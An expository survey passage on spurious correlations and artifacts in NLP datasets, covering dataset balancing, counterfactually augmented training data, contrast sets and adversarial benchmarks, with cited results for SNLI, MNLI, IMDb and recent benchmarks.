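In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) accept that any word can mislead a model and argue that the same is true of any combination of words. In their example training set of four reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set meets the 2021 condition. But a model can still label every example correctly by memorizing the word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

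One could also balance pairs of features, but this eventually removes the information needed to predict the label. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two features is present (the XOR function). Neither feature predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. Balancing the pairs would mean adding all four possible inputs again with the opposite labels, after which the features would no longer help predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove all spurious correlations and still leave a task for a model to learn.

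The 2021 definition only requires balance in single features, which the XOR data already has, so the XOR example isn't an objection to the definition as it stands. But it does raise the question of why only single features should be balanced, since the argument that "amazing" can be negated applies equally to "very good". Gardner and colleagues concede in a footnote that their choice of what counts as a simple feature is "somewhat arbitrary", and that one might want to control for more complex features too.

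In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested what happens in practice. Dodge and Smith had also worked on the 2021 paper. The team weighted each training example so that the labels would be as evenly split as possible for thousands of words at once, in SNLI, QQP (pairs of questions that may be duplicates) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). The table shows how far the labels were from an even split, on average, over all the words and over 200 randomly chosen word pairs.

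| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Reweighting the data to balance single words across labels made word pairs less balanced in all three datasets. After training on the reweighted data, RoBERTa-large was still more accurate on SNLI and QQP examples whose label was the usual one for their words. On SNLI, that may be because the reweighting removed less than a third of the imbalance. QQP is a better test because the reweighting removed more than two thirds of the imbalance, and strong evidence of bias remained there too. On QNLI, the evidence of bias was weak before reweighting and disappeared afterward. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models may have relearned the word biases through the word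 pairs. They also consider the possibility that unusual combinations of word and label still came from a small number of examples, regardless of how much weight each one had.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. Texts leave most of their context unstated, and readers fill it in with defaults, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift or that an elephant is usually taller than a zebra. A model would not learn these defaults from data in which they were no more likely than their opposites. This is a good argument against balancing everything in the training data, but a weaker one against a balanced test set, which can check whether a model gives up a default when the text contradicts it. The 2021 paper calls for competency data for evaluation and only "presumably" for training.

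Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend three alternatives to balancing datasets: training on more examples of phenomena such as negation and sarcasm, letting models decline to answer, and using few or no training examples. To show why models should be able to decline, they gave a RoBERTa model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. The model called it positive with 99.99% confidence. They acknowledge that a model given few or no training examples could still pick up correlations in pretraining, as Razeghi and colleagues found for arithmetic in the same year.

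### Pizza and "amazing"

Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" in the review "the pizza was amazing" are correlated with positive sentiment. The 2021 definition treats the two correlations alike. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that they differ, because we can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but not reviewers who use "amazing" to mean "terrible". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the review positive, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

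Eisenstein calls a label counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word never changes the label. He uses a small artificial grammar to show that either this property or the 2021 condition can hold without the other. Half of the grammar's sentences are about pizza and half are about sushi. A share (1 + α)/2 of the pizza sentences are positive, where α sets how strongly pizza is associated with praise. If α is 0.2, 60% of the pizza sentences are positive, even though changing the food never changes the label.

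A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose every sentence uses either "was" or "wasn't", followed by a word of praise or complaint. If half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones are negated, neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label by itself, but changing either one reverses the label.

Gardner and colleagues would accept that last case, which is what they mean by a competency problem. But the case is unusual, because half of all favorable reviews would have to take the form "the pizza wasn't disappointing". A larger grammar would need many more such coincidences, so Eisenstein concludes that natural data will almost never meet the condition, even if the annotators have no bias in any ordinary sense. He thinks the 2021 paper puts too much of the blame on annotators.

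Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words like "pizza", which predict the label although the label doesn't depend on them. Word counts alone can't identify these words, because that takes some knowledge of the task. The 2021 paper uses such knowledge in its analysis of the parsing data, where it doesn't count some strong correlations as artifacts because grammar explains them. For example, a phrase with "of" almost never attaches to the verb "have". Eisenstein's approach has a drawback too, since he doubts that anyone can write down a full causal model of language. The z-test needs only a labeled dataset, so it can produce a list of suspect words for someone who knows the task to review.

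### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

Even with knowledge of the task, it isn't obvious how to treat the word "not". If the premise is that a difference "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is that it "will not grow", the label is contradiction, and removing "not" would change it. But many sentences contain "not" without contradicting the premise.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such cases with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. For sentiment, the name of a film's director scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. For contradiction, "not" scores high on necessity and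 low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it together with the rest of the sentence.

The distinction affects what balancing can achieve. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied text. They added two exclamation marks to some hypotheses, mostly neutral ones, as an irrelevant feature. They then balanced the labels, trained on examples with the marks and tested on examples without them, and vice versa. The model did about equally well on both groups. When they did the same with word overlap between premise and hypothesis, a model trained on high-overlap examples did badly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap didn't predict the label in its training data. The model needs different knowledge for the two groups, which it doesn't get from balanced labels.

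They also found that the measured effect of a shortcut can vary widely between tests. For example, a model might predict that a hypothesis follows from the premise whenever it is made of the premise's words. HANS, a test set built to catch this, contains many pairs for which that prediction is wrong. RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of those pairs right, compared with 93.6% of similar pairs taken from MNLI itself. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so the low score there may come partly from unfamiliar grammar. The MNLI score may be too high, because those pairs come from the same collection as the training data and may contain other artifacts that help the model.

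The 2021 paper says that a competent speaker would not decide on the presence of "amazing" alone. Joshi and colleagues read this as an objection to any reliance on a single feature, but it is compatible with their account of "not". The real disagreement is over the data. Joshi and colleagues argue that a necessary word will normally be correlated with the label even when nobody has introduced a bias, so an even split between labels isn't the natural state of the data. Their definitions are hard to apply, though, because someone has to judge how the label would change in each edited example. They also admit that, taken strictly, their definition could make every feature spurious.

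### Recent tests

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts from nearly the same definition and adds a check on whether a model uses the correlation. A language model proposes patterns, and a statistical test keeps those that predict a label. Another language model then edits examples to remove a pattern while preserving the correct answer. If the classifier becomes less confident in the associated label, it was relying on the pattern.

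On MNLI, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it made its label's odds ten times higher, so a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. On film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 word patterns tested. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because in their view sentiment words are what the task measures. The result is only weak evidence against treating "amazing" like "cat", because an edit that keeps a review positive can swap one word of praise for another, and a model that only counted words of praise would give the same prediction. It also doesn't show that BERT can tell when "amazing" is sarcastic.

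The evidence is less direct for large language models than for BERT and RoBERTa, which are smaller and older. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using mostly single words and word pairs. The classifiers predicted the answers noticeably better than chance on nine of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the 2021 test looks at one feature at a time and so misses combinations. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the questions the classifiers got right. The statistical evidence for this was moderate, and those questions may just have been easier.

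Datasets written by language models violate the 2021 condition far more severely than SNLI does. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had three models write hypotheses for SNLI's premises. GPT-4 used the word "swimming" more than 16,000 times, and the label was contradiction in 92% of those cases. On the z-test, that is more than 100 standard errors from an even split, when about five would be enough to reject one. A simple classifier that used only ten words got over 60% of the labels right on each of the machine-written datasets, but barely beat guessing on SNLI.

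The data used to judge chatbots has similar patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first part of their method to RewardBench 2, which tests the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. In its safety section, the presence of an apologetic refusal perfectly predicted which answer was marked as better. They didn't test whether any scoring model relies on this. A preference for refusals may also be what a safety test should reward, and the correlation alone doesn't show whether it is.

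Language models can also help repair a dataset. In SNLI, every hypothesis that contains "nobody is" has the label contradiction. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, kept such hypotheses and had a language model rewrite the premises to change the label, which reduced the share of contradictions among these examples to one half. This still doesn't meet the 2021 condition, because SNLI has three labels and the rewritten examples are all entailments, so no example with "nobody is" has the neutral label.

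## How do contrast sets differ from counterfactual training data and adversarial benchmarks?

Counterfactually augmented data consists of much the same edits as contrast sets, but researchers add them to the training data instead of testing with them. Adversarial benchmarks are tests, as contrast sets are, but their makers choose examples because a particular model gets them wrong.

### Training on edited examples

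Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers 65 cents per review to reverse the sentiment of IMDb film reviews. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make only the necessary changes. If a bad review of a horror film and its favorable rewrite both contain "horror", training on the pair gives a model no evidence that the word signals a bad review.

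For their main comparison, the team trained models on either 3,400 original reviews or 1,700 originals and their 1,700 rewrites. BERT's accuracy was as follows:

| Test data | Originals only (%) | Originals and rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, original reviews | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| IMDb, rewritten reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter messages | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |

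The gain on rewritten reviews is weak evidence, because the training and test rewrites came from the same process and may share the same patterns. The rewrites do have recognizable features, since BERT could tell them from the originals 77.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues say they did not supply contrast sets as training data because a model could find new shortcuts of this kind in the edits. The last three rows are more convincing, because the mixed data did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp across five types of model.

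The team also had workers edit SNLI pairs, changing either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. Together, the original and edited pairs made a training set of about 8,300. But the team tested the resulting models only on SNLI and on its own edited pairs.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone, then tested each model on MNLI. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but the mixed data did no better than the same number of ordinary examples. One likely reason is that minimal edits repeat most of the original's wording. The mixed data contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data.

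The edits even hurt performance on one test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase leaves the correct label unchanged but contains a negation, which models tend to associate with contradiction. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on the mixed data than after training on either of the other two sets. Kaushik and colleagues found that "no" was among the ten words workers inserted most often when turning an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, which may explain the result.

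### Why the edits can backfire

Workers who edit an example choose one of many possible changes. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) use the premise that a lady stands near her two children, who are eating pizza. A worker can turn the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word then appears equally often with both labels, so a simple model learns to rely only on the verb. It will miss the contradiction in "The three children near the lady are eating something".

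Joshi and He prove a version of this for a linear model. If editors change every feature that legitimately determines the label, the model learns to ignore the spurious ones. If they change only some of the legitimate features, the unchanged ones look spurious too, and the model may do worse than with no edits.

To test this on real data, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples, half originals and half edits of a single type. The table compares training on insertions with training on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples.

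| Type of edit in the test | Ordinary SNLI (%) | Insertions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 74.9 | 79.3 |
| Deleted words | 65.8 | 69.8 |
| Replaced words | 75.2 | 67.8 |
| Changed numbers | 74.4 | 66.3 |
| Changed negation | 69.3 | 55.0 |

The pattern was less clear on BoolQ, where training on replaced words raised accuracy on changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%. Mixing more types of edit also improved accuracy on MNLI with the same amount of data. This suggests that the problem is a lack of variety in the edits rather than editing itself.

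More data of the same kind did not solve the problem. On SNLI, the edited data helped only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% without it, while RoBERTa, a stronger model, scored 70.0% with it and 73.8% without it. These results don't contradict the earlier gains on film reviews, which came from a different task and mostly from weaker models, but they show that those gains don't carry over to inference.

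Looser edits may add some of the missing variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely. In some settings, the model's rewrites were better training data for sentiment analysis than the human ones.

Contrast sets are still useful as tests despite these problems. A set that covers only one kind of edit can reveal an error, even though a model trained on it might ignore everything else. Huang and colleagues recommend such edits for testing and doubt only their value for training, because workers seem to take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one.

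### When do edits remove a bias?

In the 2021 paper on competency problems, Gardner and colleagues worked out when edits would remove the correlation between a word and a label. They imagine someone who takes examples from a biased dataset, edits them and labels the results. For a word that appears in an edited text, two probabilities matter:

- e is the probability that the editor added the word, so that the original did not contain it.
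- s, the edit sensitivity, is the probability that the edit changed the label.

If the word was already in the original, the original label was positive with probability 1/(2 − r), where r is the strength of the annotators' bias. If the editor added the word, that probability is 1/2, provided that words occur independently of one another. The edit then reverses the label with probability s. Combining these steps, the share p of positive labels among edited texts with the word differs from one half by

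p − 1/2 = r(1 − e)(1 − 2s) / (2(2 − r)).

This is zero only if the data had no bias to begin with (r = 0), the editor added every word afresh (e = 1), or the label changes half of the time (s = 1/2). The second is impossible in practice, because an edited text would share no words with its original. Gardner and colleagues therefore advise editors to change the label about half of the time.

Suppose r = 0.5, so 67% of the original texts with the word are positive, and the editor never adds the word. With a sensitivity of 0.5, 50% of the edited texts with the word are positive. With a sensitivity of 1, 33% are positive, which is the same bias in the opposite direction.

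The paper compares two of the 2020 contrast sets. In BoolQ, the median sensitivity was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions had a detectable bias, although many in the original questions did. In IMDb, every edit changed the label, so the sensitivity was 1, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. Both results fit the formula. But the datasets also differ in other ways, such as text length, so the comparison can't show that sensitivity caused the difference in artifacts.

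The theorem also assumes that the edited examples are used without their originals. Keeping both, as Kaushik and colleagues did, reverses the advice. If every edit changes the label, a word the editor leaves alone appears once with each label in every pair, and its bias disappears. If only half of the edits change the label, the combined share in the example above is 58%, so half of the bias remains. This balancing of labels within pairs explains why "horror" stopped predicting a bad review in Kaushik and colleagues' combined data. It also means that the IMDb result is not a defect in a contrast set, which scores the original and the edited review together.

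The theorem rests on assumptions that Gardner and colleagues say "are not realistically achievable" for human edits. It requires the choice of words to be independent of whether the label changes. If an editor changed exactly half of the labels, but always by adding "not" to a positive review, "not" would become a new artifact. (The published theorem is a correction, made after Sarthak Jain found an error in the original proof.) Gardner and colleagues treat the result as a guideline and recommend that dataset authors check both edit sensitivity and word statistics during editing.

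They add some advice for collecting data in the first place:

- Use more annotators, which averages out personal habits but not habits that everyone shares.
- Prompt writers with pictures instead of text, or give them randomly chosen words to include, so that the instructions don't suggest the same phrases to everyone.
- Consider collecting the training and test data by different processes, so that an artifact of one is less likely to help on the other.

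In the abstract for his Edinburgh talk *Contrastive evaluation and learning in NLP*, Gardner (2021) presents minimal pairs as a partial solution for evaluation and calls the problem "more challenging" in training. As a start on training, he offers what he calls "a very narrow solution", which trains neural module networks to be consistent on related examples. These models break a question into steps and assign each step to a small specialized network. For instance, if two questions about a football game both require finding the touchdowns, the model should find the same touchdowns for both. This constrains the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, but it requires related questions and a model whose steps can be inspected.

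### Adversarial examples and adversarial data collection

The word "adversarial" covers two practices, and contrast sets differ from both.

| Kind of data | How people make it | Role of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast set | Edit a test example, usually so that the gold label changes | None |
| Adversarial example | Change an input so that a model's answer changes but the gold label does not | Its answer must change |
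| Adversarial data collection | Write or select examples that a model gets wrong | Its errors decide which examples to keep |

In the 2020 paper, Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. Adversarial examples expose models that react to changes that shouldn't matter, while contrast sets usually expose models that fail to react to changes that should matter.

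Gardner's view of adversarial data collection has been more mixed. He helped create DROP and Quoref, whose crowd workers wrote questions while a model trained on SQuAD tried to answer them. The workers could see when it succeeded and learned to ask harder questions. In 2019, Gardner and colleagues recommended wider use of the method. They saw an advantage in making a new dataset differ from an old one, but worried that workers might only tweak the wording until the model failed.

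DROP also shows the limits of the method. Even with the SQuAD model filtering their questions, the workers left the patterns that DROP's contrast set later targeted, such as "How many" questions whose answer was usually 2. A model trained to copy phrases from a passage couldn't learn this pattern, so it couldn't filter out the questions that followed it.

By 2020, Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing of contrast sets to avoid any one model's quirks, although they let editors try a model on a few early edits to see which phenomena deserved attention. This rule was about testing the boundary around existing examples, while the 2019 advice was about building whole datasets, so the rule was not a general rejection of adversarial data collection.

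### The case for a moving target

Other researchers have people write examples with a model in the loop. Adversarial NLI, a 2020 dataset, collected inference examples this way, and Dynabench, a platform for building benchmarks, asks a broad group of annotators to fool a reference model. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, quote Dynabench's reasons, which are that benchmarks "saturate" and "have artifacts", and that researchers overfit to them. People can write new examples in response to each new model, whereas a fixed test loses its value once models score near the top. Contrast sets are also fixed, and the one for IMDb has largely lost its value for this reason.

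Bowman and Dahl accept the complaints but oppose fixing benchmarks by selecting examples that current models fail. In their view, such examples are neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Selecting them can stop a benchmark from testing whole skills that the reference model already has, even though a later model might lack them. It also rewards models for making different errors from the reference model, rather than fewer errors.

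Suppose that a reference model and a new model each get 800 of 1,000 questions right, but only 40 of their 200 errors are on the same questions. On a benchmark made of the reference model's 200 errors, the reference model scores 0% and the new model scores 80%, although both score 80% on the full set. Contrast sets avoid this problem because no model selects the examples.

Bowman and Dahl propose building better i.i.d. benchmarks, with wider coverage, more reliable labels, enough examples to detect small improvements, and measures that discourage social bias. This conflicts with Gardner's 2019 call for test data from a different distribution. They also warn that experts who write examples tend to favor the phenomena that experts study, which they consider acceptable in a diagnostic test but harmful in a benchmark meant to set priorities for the field. The warning applies to contrast sets,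 because their writers work from a list of phenomena, and it supports using them alongside an ordinary test set. Size is another reason to keep both. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting a one-point improvement at around 80% accuracy takes a few thousand examples, and most contrast sets have fewer.

### Selection and variation in recent benchmarks

Adversarial selection is now common in tests of expert knowledge. For Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, the organizers rejected any question that leading models could answer. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity’s Last Exam* (2026), GPT-4o initially scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. These scores are low partly because of how the questions were selected, so they don't show how much of a subject a model knows.

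*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a project to collect mathematics questions, accepts a question only if at most three of five chosen models answer it correctly. Its rules also exclude questions that models fail for trivial reasons, such as mistaking a variable called π for the number. This exclusion guards against the kind of quirk that worried Gardner and colleagues, but it relies on contributors to recognize such quirks.

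*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial selection with small variations. Its questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It includes only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. The exam has 544 prompts in families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes each family as one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

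On a single try, the five best of 18 models got between 96% and 98% of the prompts right. When one error on any variation or repeated try failed the whole family of prompts, a rule similar to contrast consistency, they averaged 86%, and the best scored 92.4%.

But the exam measures more than a model's decision boundary. Repeating a question tests whether the model answers consistently, not where that boundary lies. Some of the drop also comes from requiring several correct answers at once. A model that gets each prompt right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all four in a family right only 89% of the time, even with one try at each. Unlike the edits in a contrast set, the variations aren't designed to change the correct answer while leaving a suspected shortcut in place.

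Kelly and colleagues required each original question to have "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so much of the remaining weakness may lie in reading pictures rather than understanding language.

The 2026 test that gave GPT-5.4 reworded logic questions isolates variation better because it changes a question's wording but not its logic. But it checks only whether a model keeps its answer when it should. A model that ignored the relevant part of every question could pass such a test but would fail a contrast set in which that part determines the answer.
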